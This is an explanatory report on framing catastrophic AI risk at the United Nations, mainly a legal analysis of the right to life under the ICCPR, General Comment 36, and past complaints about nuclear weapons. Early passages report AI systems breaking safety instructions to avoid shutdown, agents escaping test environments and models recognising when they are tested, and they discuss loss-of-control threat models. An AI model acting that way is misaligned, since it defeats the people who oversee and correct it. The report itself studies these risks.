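# Presenting catastrophic AI risk at the United Nations in the language of human rights and future generations

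## The risks, the UN bodies and three ways of describing the problem

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control over the future. Researchers and AI developers mostly discuss it in terms of probabilities, safety tests and extinction. Diplomats at the United Nations are used to other terms. Member states have negotiated texts on human rights since the 1940s, and in 2024 they adopted the Declaration on Future Generations. Anyone who wants the UN to act on the risk therefore has to decide how to describe it. In September 2026 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, used the bluntest description and warned of an "existential risk to humanity" (Katanich, 2026, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity*). Other advocates prefer to speak of the right to life, or of what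 people alive today owe later generations.

### Two dangers

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their interests, but experts agree on little beyond that. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, compared definitions from laws, reports and academic papers. They found disagreement about how capable the AI would have to be and whether people could ever regain control. They instead proposed a scale based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm, but people can contain it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

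The evidence so far is a warning sign rather than a catastrophe, and sits at the bottom of that scale or below it. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts, noted that AI systems in laboratory tests had violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Türk has raised concern about reports of AI agents escaping their testing environments, according to Geo News' *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* (2026). The Panel is worried about what comes next because it found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It also noted that leading models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes a reassuring test result less reliable.

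Mass-casualty risk is the chance that AI contributes to deaths on a very large scale, whether or not anyone loses control of it. The usual example is an engineered disease, where the AI may do exactly what its user wants. The Panel reported that AI is steadily lowering the expertise a person needs to develop and deploy bioengineered agents. It also listed the subject among its evidence gaps, because researchers still have a poor understanding of how large the risk is and what starting a pandemic on purpose would require.

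Not every catastrophe is existential. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, reserve "existential risk" for threats that could plausibly end in human extinction or in a drastic and permanent curtailment of progress. They set the threshold for a "global catastrophic risk" at the loss of 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. UN debates follow no such threshold, and a disease that killed about 80 million people would count as mass death in any of them.

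### Texts that bind and texts that do not

A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The important one here is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) of 1966, whose Article 6 protects the right to life. A state that has ratified it owes that protection to everyone under its jurisdiction and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to provide it.

Article 6 has only a few paragraphs, most of them about the death penalty. Deciding what it requires in situations its drafters never imagined falls largely to the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty and publishes interpretations called "general comments". In General Comment 36, from 2018, the Committee interpreted the right to life as requiring states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies. A general comment is not binding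 by itself, but it has more authority than an ordinary opinion. In 2010 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that it was not obliged to follow the Committee's reading of the treaty but should give it "great weight".

A declaration is a statement of shared intent. States adopt it without ratifying it, and no court can hold them to it as it could to a treaty. Lawyers call such texts soft law, which creates expectations and political commitments. The Declaration on Future Generations, annexed to the Pact for the Future of September 2024, is an example. The content of soft law sometimes becomes binding later. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was a non-binding text in 1948, and states put much of it into a treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), in 1966. The treaty took effect in 1976.

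### Who can do what

| Body | Who sits on it | What it can do | Where its power stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Committee | 18 independent experts | Reviews how states apply the ICCPR, publishes general comments, hears complaints from individuals | Hears complaints only against states that accept the procedure, and cannot enforce its findings |
| Human Rights Council | 47 states, which the General Assembly elects | Debates, adopts resolutions, appoints investigators, reviews every UN member's record | Its resolutions do not bind states |
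| High Commissioner for Human Rights | One official, with an office (OHCHR) | Warns, reports, advises governments | Cannot compel anyone |
| General Assembly | All 193 member states, with one vote each | Adopts declarations and the texts of treaties, creates new bodies, asks the International Court of Justice for legal opinions | Its resolutions on a subject like AI are recommendations |

The Human Rights Committee and the Human Rights Council have similar names but very different jobs. The Committee is a small group of experts who interpret a treaty, while the Council is made up of governments, which vote according to their political interests.

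None of the four can order a company to stop training a model, or order a government to make the company stop. Within the UN, only the Security Council can impose binding measures on every member state, and the United States and China each hold a veto there. The Council first discussed AI in July 2023, as the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) noted in *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?* (2023).

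When Rhodes and Kemp first surveyed this field in 2019, they called the development of human-level machine intelligence "the most neglected area of international AI law". Two newer forums deal only with AI. In 2025 the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence but does not prescribe policy. According to the United Nations (2026), the Panel will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. The other forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a recurring meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. According to Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, it first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. The Assembly confined both forums to non-military matters, so the Panel can study how AI might help a terrorist make a pathogen, but not a government's weapons programme.

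### The same danger in three sentences

Framing means choosing which features of a problem to stress, and in whose vocabulary, without changing the underlying facts. An advocate who speaks to a UN meeting in risk language might put it like this:

> Advanced AI could escape human control or help someone kill millions of people, so the countries where it is built should agree on red lines and require independent tests before companies release the most powerful systems.

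Red lines are internationally agreed prohibitions on certain AI behaviours or uses. Türk has called for them too, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. The advocate is asking for an agreement, in practice mostly between the governments of the United States and China. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Companies in those two countries also develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

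The request relies on scientific evidence and each government's interest in its own survival. The Panel can vouch for the first half of the sentence but not the second, because recommending policy is outside its mandate. A government that considers the danger small, or expects its rivals to cheat, can refuse the request without breaking any promise.

In right-to-life language the sentence becomes:

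> Advanced AI could escape human control or help someone kill millions of people. This is a reasonably foreseeable threat to life, so Article 6 of the ICCPR requires every state party to take reasonable steps against it, including regulating the companies that build such AI.

The wording has changed from "should" to "has a duty". The advocate now addresses each state separately, and no state can excuse itself on the grounds that others have not joined a deal. The request is also less specific than before, because "reasonable steps" lets each government choose its own measures. The argument relies on the Committee's non-binding interpretation of a binding treaty.

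Much depends on what counts as "reasonably foreseeable". When the Panel launched its report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). His remark is not a legal finding, but it makes it harder for a government to claim later that it was taken by surprise.

The bigger difficulty is that the ICCPR's complaints procedure is open mainly against countries that build little of the most advanced AI. China signed the ICCPR in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992 but does not accept the complaints procedure. So nobody can bring a complaint about AI to the Committee against either of them.

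The third version uses the language of future generations:

> Advanced AI that escaped human control or helped someone kill millions of people could deprive future generations of their lives and their choices. The states that adopted the 2024 Declaration on Future Generations promised to safeguard those generations' interests, and they should keep that promise before they let companies build such AI.

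An appeal to future generations reaches all UN members at once, including China and the United States. Its request is the vaguest of the three, since two governments could both claim to be safeguarding future interests while one slows AI development and the other speeds it up. It rests on a political promise. A government that breaks the promise may be embarrassed, but no one can take it before the Human Rights Committee for doing so, and the people it has let down cannot vote or complain. The appeal does let the advocate talk directly about permanence. On this view, a catastrophe that closes off the whole future is worse than one from which humanity recovers, even if both kill the same number of people now alive.

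### Replace, add, or change with the room

An advocate can use these sentences in different ways. One is to replace risk language altogether, dropping the word "existential" and any mention of extinction, and to talk only about Article 6 or only about the Declaration. This is attractive because delegates will at least recognise an argument about a state's duty to protect life. By contrast, in Johnson's account, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, felt obliged to tell the Global Dialogue that the prospect of ever more intelligent machines "sounds like science fiction" before insisting that it was a real possibility.

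Another way is to add the new language to the old. Türk did this in a letter to governments and AI developers in September 2026. According to The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026), he wrote of existential risks, "generations of humanity to come" and rules "grounded in international human rights law". This combination gives every reader something to agree with and something to object to.

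The remaining option is to vary the language by forum, using the right to life for the human rights bodies in Geneva, future generations for the General Assembly in New York, and risk for the Panel and the Dialogue. This fits how the UN already divides the subject. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI discusses loss of control in its findings on security and covers human rights in a separate chapter. That chapter cites the ICCPR articles on privacy, freedom of thought, freedom of expression and political participation, in connection with deepfakes and elections, but not Article 6, on the right to life. At the Dialogue, Guterres similarly limited his discussion of human rights to dignity, discrimination and the use of machines in courts, hospitals and policing. In 2023, IHRB complained that governments and companies had given the human rights framework little prominence in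 their AI initiatives.

An advocate who raises the right to life in a discussion about loss of control is therefore connecting two subjects that UN experts and officials have mostly discussed separately. Varying the language from meeting to meeting avoids the need to connect them. But many UN meetings are public and the same governments attend most of them, so a diplomat who hears a different problem described at each may reasonably ask which one the advocate believes in.

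Whether this language helps depends on whether the aim is legitimacy, legal force or allies. Legitimacy grows if delegations come to treat the danger as proper UN business and not as the preoccupation of a few companies and their critics. Legal force is narrower and easier to check. It grows only if a state takes on a new obligation, or if some body can hear a claim that it previously had to turn away. Allies could come from the 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance, according to UN trade and development figures cited by the Panel. Such a country has the same vote in the General Assembly as the United States.

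The drawbacks are harder to foresee. New language can distort the danger, for instance if listeners conclude that the kind of impact assessment they already use for privacy would take care of it. It can alienate people whom the old language did not, such as officials who hear "human rights" as an accusation against their own government. It can also cause delay. States took 28 years to get from the Universal Declaration to a treaty in force, while one study that the Panel cites found that the length of the software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months.

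## The legal argument that catastrophic AI risk falls under the right to life

Article 6 of the ICCPR first states that every human being has an inherent right to life, that the law shall protect this right, and that no one may be arbitrarily deprived of life. The ban on arbitrary killing mainly restricts governments' own acts, such as police shootings and executions. It is little help against a government that merely lets a company build dangerous AI, so the argument has to start from the requirement that the law protect life.

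### From Article 6 to a duty to regulate

The most authoritative account of the right to life is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*. In it, the Committee warns against reading the right narrowly (paragraph 3) and says states must adopt "any appropriate laws or other measures" to protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats" (paragraph 18).

In paragraph 21 the Committee required states to exercise "due diligence" against threats from people and firms they do not control, which means making a serious effort but not guaranteeing a result. Its examples include private hospitals, transport companies and security firms, which it expects states to keep under "continuous supervision". A government is responsible if it never inspects a hospital, though not for every mistake the hospital makes. The same reasoning would apply to AI developers.

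In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that states have an international obligation to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. The argument has to go through states because, as they acknowledge, companies have no direct legal obligations under human rights law. They point out that the threat need not come from a human being. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to protect life to natural disasters, and the Human Rights Committee has applied it to diseases. So a state could owe people protection from an AI system that nobody controls and nobody meant to be harmful.

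In paragraph 7, the Committee said that threats can put a state in breach of its duty "even if such threats and situations do not result in loss of life". Advocates need this step most, because a duty that arose only after people died could not help prevent extinction. But the Committee's authority for it is *Chongwe v. Zambia*, in which police shot and wounded an opposition politician, nearly killing him. That is very different from a danger that exists mainly in forecasts and laboratory tests.

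The duty also extends to people in other countries. Under paragraph 22, a state must regulate activities on its territory, expressly including those of companies based there, that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people elsewhere. In paragraph 63, the Committee treated the people affected as within the state's jurisdiction. On this reading, a country that hosts an AI developer owes this duty to people in Kenya, for example, as well as to its own residents.

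Finally, paragraph 21 limits the duty to "reasonable, positive measures that do not impose disproportionate burdens" on states. This answers the obvious objection that a duty to prevent foreseeable deaths would oblige a rich country to prevent every death in the world that it could. It also gives a reluctant government its best defence, since it can argue that slowing AI down would mean giving up too much growth or too many new medicines.

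### Weapons, pathogens and cyberattacks

The Committee came close to discussing AI only in paragraph 65, which is about weapons. It thought that autonomous weapon systems "should not be developed and put into operation" unless it was clear that their use would comply with Article 6. That puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon. Many people who worry about advanced AI would like the same rule for the most powerful general-purpose models, so that developers would have to show a model is safe before releasing it. But the Committee wrote the rule for weapons, and a general-purpose model does not become a weapon just because somebody could misuse it.

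Paragraph 66, on weapons of mass destruction, is more useful. The Committee described such weapons as causing "destruction of human life on a catastrophic scale". It said states must take "all necessary measures" to stop them from spreading, including measures to keep them away from non-state actors. If AI is lowering the expertise needed to make a dangerous pathogen, as the UN's scientific panel on AI has reported, regulating that AI looks like a measure against the spread of biological weapons. An advocate would not have to show that the AI itself is a weapon. "All necessary measures" is also a stricter standard than "reasonable" ones.

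Paragraph 66 requires states to do these things "in accordance with their international obligations", so a government can reply that the paragraph adds nothing to treaties it has already joined. Still, the treaties in the Committee's footnote include the Biological Weapons Convention, to which both the United States and China belong.

In paragraph 26, on preparing for disasters, the Committee said that, where necessary, states "should" have contingency plans for events including earthquakes, radioactive accidents and "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services". It used "should" here rather than the "must" of paragraphs 21 and 22.

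The text never mentions loss of control, which makes it the harder of the two dangers to fit under Article 6. A loss of control that killed nobody would probably fall outside the article, because the Committee defined deprivation of life in paragraph 6 as harm that goes beyond injury and ends life. An advocate could appeal to the right to "a life with dignity" in paragraph 3, but that would be a stretch.

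### What a state should have seen coming

The Committee never defined "reasonably foreseeable". The best-developed test comes from the European Court of Human Rights in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father, and the family argued that the police should have stopped him. The Court asked whether the authorities "knew or ought to have known" of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person, and found that the family had not shown this.

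Catastrophic AI risk fits the *Osman* test poorly, because the potential victims are everyone rather than particular people, and nobody can say when the harm would come. The Committee's phrase "reasonably foreseeable" sounds looser, and Druzin and colleagues argue that it covers threats that are not imminent. But in a footnote to paragraph 7 of General Comment 36, the Committee cites the paragraph of *Osman* that contains the stricter test. A government's lawyers could use that footnote to argue that the Committee meant much the same thing.

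The European Court has relaxed the test. In *Mastromatteo v. Italy* (2002), it accepted that a state can owe the duty to society in general, not only to identifiable people. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) is closer to AI risk. Methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the slum beside it, two years after an expert report warned the authorities about the gas. The Court treated the risk as immediate even though it had existed for years.

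An advocate would hope to prove that officials also failed to act on an expert warning about AI. The comparison is limited because engineers understood methane, the people in danger lived next to the tip, and the judges were ruling on an explosion that had already happened. Druzin and colleagues cite the case as evidence that the duty covers dangers that have not yet materialised. Strictly speaking that is right, because the duty existed before the explosion, but the Court already had proof that a rubbish tip could explode.

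They also rely on a climate complaint, *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, in which the Human Rights Committee considered threats to life 10 to 15 years away but did not find a breach of Article 6. A statement by Yuval Shany, the lead author of General Comment 36, supports their argument better. While the Committee was drafting the comment, he said that states could not protect life effectively by intervening at the last minute and had to deal with the causes.

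### What governments and developers have acknowledged

The easiest way to prove that a state could foresee a risk is to cite its own statements. Since 2023, some people worried about AI have argued on this basis that the United States may already be in breach of Article 6. Their main evidence is a White House document from that year, an update to the national strategic plan for AI research. It lists among long-term risks "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work. They argue that the government could hardly call the danger unforeseeable when one of its own offices had described it in writing. They also argue that the government knew companies were trying to build such AI and had ample power to license and supervise them.

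One sentence in a research plan is weak evidence. The term "long-term" counts against the risk being immediate, and "existential risk" can refer to a permanent loss of human potential as well as to mass death. The fallback argument, for anyone who insists on the *Osman* test, is that the release of ChatGPT made the risk "real" because it convinced ordinary people that such AI was possible. This is even weaker, because ChatGPT changed what many people believed but did not show that a later system would kill anyone.

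The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is much better, at least for weapons. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that the most powerful AI systems might pose new national security risks "in the near future", including in the development of biological and nuclear weapons. The administration had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI and wanted fewer restrictions on the industry, so its officials were not looking for a reason to regulate. In any case, the party to the treaty is the state, so what it knew under one president still counts under the next.

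Developers were more specific. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Neither company said it had proof of the danger, but a regulator who read the announcements would at least have known which questions to ask.

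For loss of control, the most useful text may be SB 53, a California law from September 2025. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, and its list of possible causes includes a model that evades its developer's control. California's legislators were not interpreting the ICCPR, but it would be awkward for the United States to argue in Geneva that nobody could foresee a risk that its most populous state has defined in law as foreseeable.

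By 2026 the UN's scientific panel and the High Commissioner had also issued warnings. These warnings do not prove that the danger is real, but under *Osman* a state is responsible for what it ought to have known as well as what it knew.

### Whether uncertainty excuses delay

Experts still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, so Druzin and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Small island states made a similar argument in the climate negotiations of the early 1990s, saying they could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us".

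Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law, covering public health and dangerous technology as well as the environment. The right to life then provides a way to apply that principle, because human rights courts and committees can hear complaints. They can cite two international courts in support. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea tied precaution to due diligence and said that the obligation applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that states must act with precaution to protect the right to life from possible serious and irreversible environmental damage.

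The paper's footnotes contain much of the case against its argument. In 2006 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel observed that the debate over whether precaution was a principle of general or customary law was "still ongoing", and that no international court had given an authoritative ruling in its favour. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body had said that outside environmental law the principle still awaited an "authoritative formulation". The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who supports a strong duty of precaution for the environment, concluded in 2007 that the principle went no further than that in general international law. The paper acknowledges all this, but its conclusion is more confident than those sources justify. Many of its best examples also concern pollution, the sea or the climate. In *Tătar v. Romania*, the European Court relied on precaution but found a breach of the right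 to private and family life, not the right to life.

General Comment 36 is the human rights text that proponents of this argument value most. In paragraph 62, the UN Human Rights Committee told states to "pay due regard to the precautionary approach", but it was discussing environmental harm and climate change. This could be an example of a wider rule, or it could equally show that the Committee knew how to write precaution into the right to life and did so for only one subject.

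The German international lawyer Silja Voeneky had seen the difficulty a decade earlier. Her book outline, *Existential Risks, the Precautionary Principle, and Human Rights* (2015), named AI as one possible source of existential risk. She wrote that precaution was binding only in specific areas of environmental law and was not a general principle requiring states to reduce catastrophic risks, so she looked for that duty in human rights. In her view, states clearly had to protect life, but it was "questionable" whether they had to assess low-probability dangers, or make researchers do so, when there was no "actual or concrete" danger yet.

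In *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks*, Voeneky (2018) asked more broadly whether binding human rights could be pillars of a system for governing such risks. She wrote that people working on these risks had until then left the human rights framework aside, and she presented the chapter as a first step towards filling that gap.

Druzin and colleagues therefore use precaution to broaden the right to life, while Voeneky turned to the right to life because she found precaution too limited. Her approach is safer, because an advocate who relies on a general precautionary principle has to win an argument that has divided lawyers since the 1990s. It is simpler to say that a threat can be reasonably foreseeable without being certain, or even likely. Governments inspect dams and nuclear plants on that basis. Precaution can then be a supporting argument,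 and the rest of the case would still stand if it were rejected.

### What the United States rejects

In October 2017, the United States submitted comments on the Committee's draft of General Comment 36, challenging both the duty to people abroad and the duty to control private actors.

The dispute about people abroad is over the word "and" in a phrase from Article 2(1) of the ICCPR, which commits each state to respect and ensure the rights of everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States holds that a person has to meet both conditions, which rules out nearly everyone outside the country. The UN Human Rights Committee reads the phrase as covering anyone who meets either condition. Its *Concluding observations on the fourth report of the United States of America* (2014) urged the country to accept that the treaty has some effect abroad. The U.S. government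 answered that the Committee already knew the American position, which the government based on the "ordinary meaning" of the article.

The Committee's position also has weak spots. Human rights bodies usually ask whether a state has power or effective control over a person, but in paragraph 63 the Committee asked whether the state has such power over the person's enjoyment of the right to life. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) noted that this "arguably expands" the usual test. The difference matters for AI because the United States might control whether a company in San Francisco releases an AI system that kills a farmer in Kenya, even though it does not control the farmer.

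There was also little precedent for the draft's wording. At that stage the draft referred to people whom a state affects in a "direct, significant and foreseeable manner", and a footnote cited the 2014 observations on the United States as support. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's record of a drafting meeting, Shany conceded that those observations did not contain the phrase. Its only other appearance was elsewhere in the same draft. The final version uses "direct and reasonably foreseeable" and still cites the 2014 observations.

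An advocate can avoid much of this argument when the risk is catastrophic. An engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI that killed people in Kenya would very probably kill people in Ohio too, and nobody disputes that the United States owes Americans their rights under the ICCPR. The duty to people at home is therefore enough to require action when the whole world is in danger, while the dispute over "and" matters for harms that fall mainly on foreigners. The American objection about private actors is harder to avoid, because it applies at home as well.

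Another way to avoid relying on the treaty is to appeal to customary law, which consists of rules that states follow because they believe the law requires them to. Customary law can bind a state that has not ratified the relevant treaty, and Druzin and colleagues say that it includes the right to life. Just Security, a law and policy website, has pointed out that the American position on territory concerns treaties such as the ICCPR and should not be taken to cover customary law. Customary law matters most for China, which has never ratified the ICCPR. But it most clearly forbids arbitrary killing by the state, and it is much less clear that it obliges a state to inspect an AI company.

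### A worked example

A hypothetical country has ratified the ICCPR and is home to a company that trains some of the world's most capable AI models, none of which has caused a death so far. The company says in its published safety policy that its next model may be able to help a novice produce a pandemic pathogen, and that it cannot rule out losing control of later ones. Officials have read the policy, but the country has no licensing system or inspectors, and no official can demand to see test results.

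| Element | AI-assisted pathogen | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| The duty covers threats from a private company (paras. 18, 21) | Strong | Strong |
| The threat is reasonably foreseeable (paras. 7, 18) | Strong | Arguable |
| The risk is "real and immediate" (*Osman*) | Weak | Weak |
| The state can be in breach before anyone dies (para. 7) | Arguable | Arguable |
| The state owes the duty to people at home (para. 63) | Strong | Strong |
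| The state owes the duty to people abroad (paras. 22, 63) | Arguable | Arguable |
| The state has failed to take reasonable measures (para. 21) | Strong | Arguable |
| Testing and supervision would not be a disproportionate burden (para. 21) | Strong | Strong |
| A halt would not be a disproportionate burden (para. 21) | Weak | Arguable |

The pathogen case is stronger because every part of it is familiar. Governments already license laboratories and restrict dangerous materials, and under paragraph 66 they are to keep weapons of mass destruction out of private hands. The company has also named a specific capability that an inspector could test for. Its policy gives a responsible official enough reason to ask for the test results, though it does not prove that the model will be dangerous.

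The government has a stronger defense when the risk is loss of control. Experts disagree about the probability, and it is hard to accuse a state of neglecting a remedy that nobody has invented. But not knowing how to solve a problem is a poor reason for refusing to examine it, and the government in this example has not asked to see any tests.

"Before anyone dies" is rated only "arguable" in both columns. The Committee's wording is clear, but it is uncertain whether the Committee would apply it to a danger that threatens everyone equally. Individuals who complain must also show that the breach affects them personally, which is a serious obstacle.

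The case in this example is strongest against a state that does nothing at all. It would be much weaker if the country had a law requiring developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and a public institute that tested some models. An advocate would then have to argue that these measures are inadequate, and international bodies generally leave governments a good deal of choice in how they meet their obligations.

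It also creates an incentive for secrecy, because a company that publishes frank warnings supplies evidence against its host government. The words "ought to have known" help a little, because a government that never asks for information cannot use its ignorance as a defence. A body that wanted to encourage candour would have to apply those words strictly.

### Supervision, but not clearly a halt

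The European Court has given the most practical account of what a state must do about a dangerous activity. In *Budayeva v. Russia*, a case about deadly mudslides, it repeated that such activities need rules on "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision". Druzin and colleagues adopt this list for AI but deliberately leave open the form of the rules.

The list could readily apply to AI. Licensing could mean that a developer needs permission to train a model above a certain size. Security would include protecting the finished model from theft, since a thief could remove its safeguards. Supervision would require officials with the skill and legal power to inspect what a company is doing, including with models it uses internally but has not released. Paragraph 26 would add an emergency plan.

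A government would find evaluation the hardest measure to refuse. Druzin and colleagues describe an ongoing duty to assess the risks of an activity, and a state can hardly decide which precautions are reasonable without assessing those risks. Testing costs little compared with training a frontier model, and leading developers already do a lot of it themselves. The duty would ensure that someone other than the developer checked the results.

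The right to life less clearly requires a halt to AI development. The technologies that the Committee explicitly wanted states to abstain from were weapons. AI may also save lives. Druzin and colleagues mention that UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has encouraged governments to use it to protect the right to life, for example against disease outbreaks. A ban would restrict researchers' freedom, and Voeneky stressed that limits on research must be proportionate even when they serve to protect life.

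Druzin and colleagues say at one point that governments should not allow an AI product onto the market until people fully understand its potential harms, including any existential threat. Taken literally, this would stop the release of every frontier model, because nobody fully understands any of them. The proposal depends on making developers prove that their products are safe, and Druzin and colleagues admit that this version of the precautionary principle lacks sufficient international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in *Pulp Mills*, a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over paper mills on a shared river.

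Critics of regulation make the opposite mistake when they treat any cost as a reason to wait. The law professor John McGinnis, for example, argues that the benefits of AI are certain while there is no consensus on the danger, and concludes that there is an "overwhelming case" against regulating for existential risk at present. Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio Declaration calls for cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, and does not require states to show that the benefits of safety exceed the costs. They add that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts "a large margin of safety" for catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate.

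A halt could still be justified later. If inspectors found that a particular model was dangerous and that no safeguard worked, stopping it might be the only adequate measure, and a burden that seems disproportionate today would be small compared with the deaths it prevented. But that argument needs evidence about a particular system, so Article 6 gives an advocate a much stronger basis for demanding inspections than for demanding a halt.

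### Who might apply the duty

A good legal argument can show that the duty is arguable, but it cannot make any institution adopt it, and the experts have so far written about other AI issues. Sancin (2024), introducing a set of papers in *Agora* on AI and the right to life, found no in-depth research on how the two interact. Shany's paper in the same collection was about autonomous weapons.

American courts are unlikely to step in, because the United States treats the ICCPR as "non-self-executing", which means that people generally cannot enforce it in court unless Congress passes a law allowing them to. Individuals cannot complain to the Committee about the United States either. Another state can if it, like the United States, has accepted a separate procedure for complaints between governments, but the Committee's role in that procedure is to help the two sides reach a settlement. The accusing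 government would also have to be willing to confront the United States publicly. Such a case could embarrass American officials into acting, or persuade them that foreigners want to impose AI regulation on them.

The Committee's regular reviews are a more modest route. Each state that has ratified the ICCPR must report on its record, and the Committee can ask what the state has done about dangerous AI without waiting for a complaint or a victim. The answers and recommendations are not binding, but the Committee reuses them. When it wrote in paragraph 22 that states must regulate what their companies do to people abroad, its footnote cited one complaint against Canada and its own earlier reviews of Canada, Germany and South Korea.

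## How complaints about nuclear weapons, colliders and climate change fared

By late 2026, no international human rights body appears to have ruled on a complaint about catastrophic AI risk, or to have publicly received one. The closest evidence comes from people who asked courts and UN committees to protect them from nuclear weapons, climate change, and a particle collider that they thought might destroy the Earth. Most lost, usually before the court or committee had decided whether their government had done enough.

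These complaints lost at the first of two stages. A court or committee first decides whether a complaint is "admissible", meaning whether it may consider the complaint at all. If it may, it then turns to the "merits" and decides whether the state broke its obligations. To get past the first stage, complainants normally have to try their domestic courts first. They also have to be victims, meaning people whom the breach has harmed or soon will harm. Human rights bodies reject complaints made on behalf of the public at large, a type of complaint known as an *actio popularis*.

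### Nuclear weapons

In 1984 the Netherlands agreed to host 48 nuclear-armed cruise missiles at an air base near Woensdrecht if arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union failed. In *E.W. et al. v. The Netherlands* (1993), 6,588 Dutch citizens told the UN Human Rights Committee that this violated their right to life, because the base would be a target in any war. They could rely on a general comment from 1984, in which the Committee had called nuclear weapons "among the greatest threats to the right to life which confront mankind today".

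The Dutch government replied that this was an *actio popularis*, a complaint brought on behalf of the public. The Committee disagreed and said that any number of people could complain together if each of them was a victim, but it found that none of them was. A victim had to show that the state had already harmed his or her enjoyment of the right or that such harm was "imminent", and the violation had to be "specific to each of them". By then the superpowers had signed a treaty that cancelled the deployment, so no cruise missiles arrived. But the complainants had also objected to other nuclear weapons still in the country, and the Committee gave the same answer about those. It added that the complaints procedure was not designed for public debate about disarmament.

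So a danger to millions of people does not disqualify a complaint, but each complainant must still show that they personally face imminent danger.

Three years later the Committee decided *Mrs. Vaihere Bordes and Mr. John Temeharo v. France* (1996). Two residents of Tahiti objected to French underground nuclear tests on the atolls of Mururoa and Fangataufa. They feared that radiation would get into the fish they ate, and that further explosions would crack the atolls and make a catastrophic accident more likely. They asked the Committee to request a halt to the tests until an independent commission had found them safe. The Committee declined at two successive sessions, and France carried out six tests.

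The Committee found the complaint inadmissible because the two complainants had not substantiated a "real threat" to their lives. It said the claim about a catastrophic accident was "highly controversial even in concerned scientific circles" and that it could not judge whether the claim was correct. France had submitted radiation measurements and the names of scientific missions that had visited the site. The complainants' lawyer conceded that it was too early to measure the contamination, since cancers can take 10 to 30 years to develop. Scientific disagreement therefore counted against the people asking for caution, which is the reverse of the precautionary principle. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to bring a complaint about loss of control over AI.

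Other European bodies also rejected complaints about the tests. The European Commission of Human Rights, which used to filter cases for the European Court, rejected a nearly identical complaint in 1995. According to European Sources Online, it said that "mere suspicion or conjecture" was not enough and that deciding between scientific reports was not its job. In *Marie-Therese Danielsson, Pierre Largenteau and Edwin Haoa v Commission* (1995), three people in French Polynesia asked a court of the European Communities to intervene. The judge found that they lacked the individual connection that Community law required, because anyone else living in the area could suffer the same harm. A rule like that would bar any complaint about extinction, because extinction would harm everyone.

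A later nuclear complaint to the UN Committee, *Aalbersberg and 2,084 other Dutch citizens v. Netherlands* (2006), challenged the Dutch government's policy position that using nuclear weapons could sometimes be lawful. The complainants argued that imminence was a completely different matter for nuclear weapons and urged the Committee to reconsider its approach. The Committee did not respond to this argument. It repeated its 1993 test and found no violation under way or imminent. An AI complainant would need to make the same argument, because once a loss of control is imminent in the ordinary sense, it may be too late to complain to the Committee.

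A complaint about a new civilian technology also failed the Committee's test. In *André Brun v. France* (2006), a protester against genetically modified crops argued that field trials endangered health and the environment, and the Committee found that he was not a victim.

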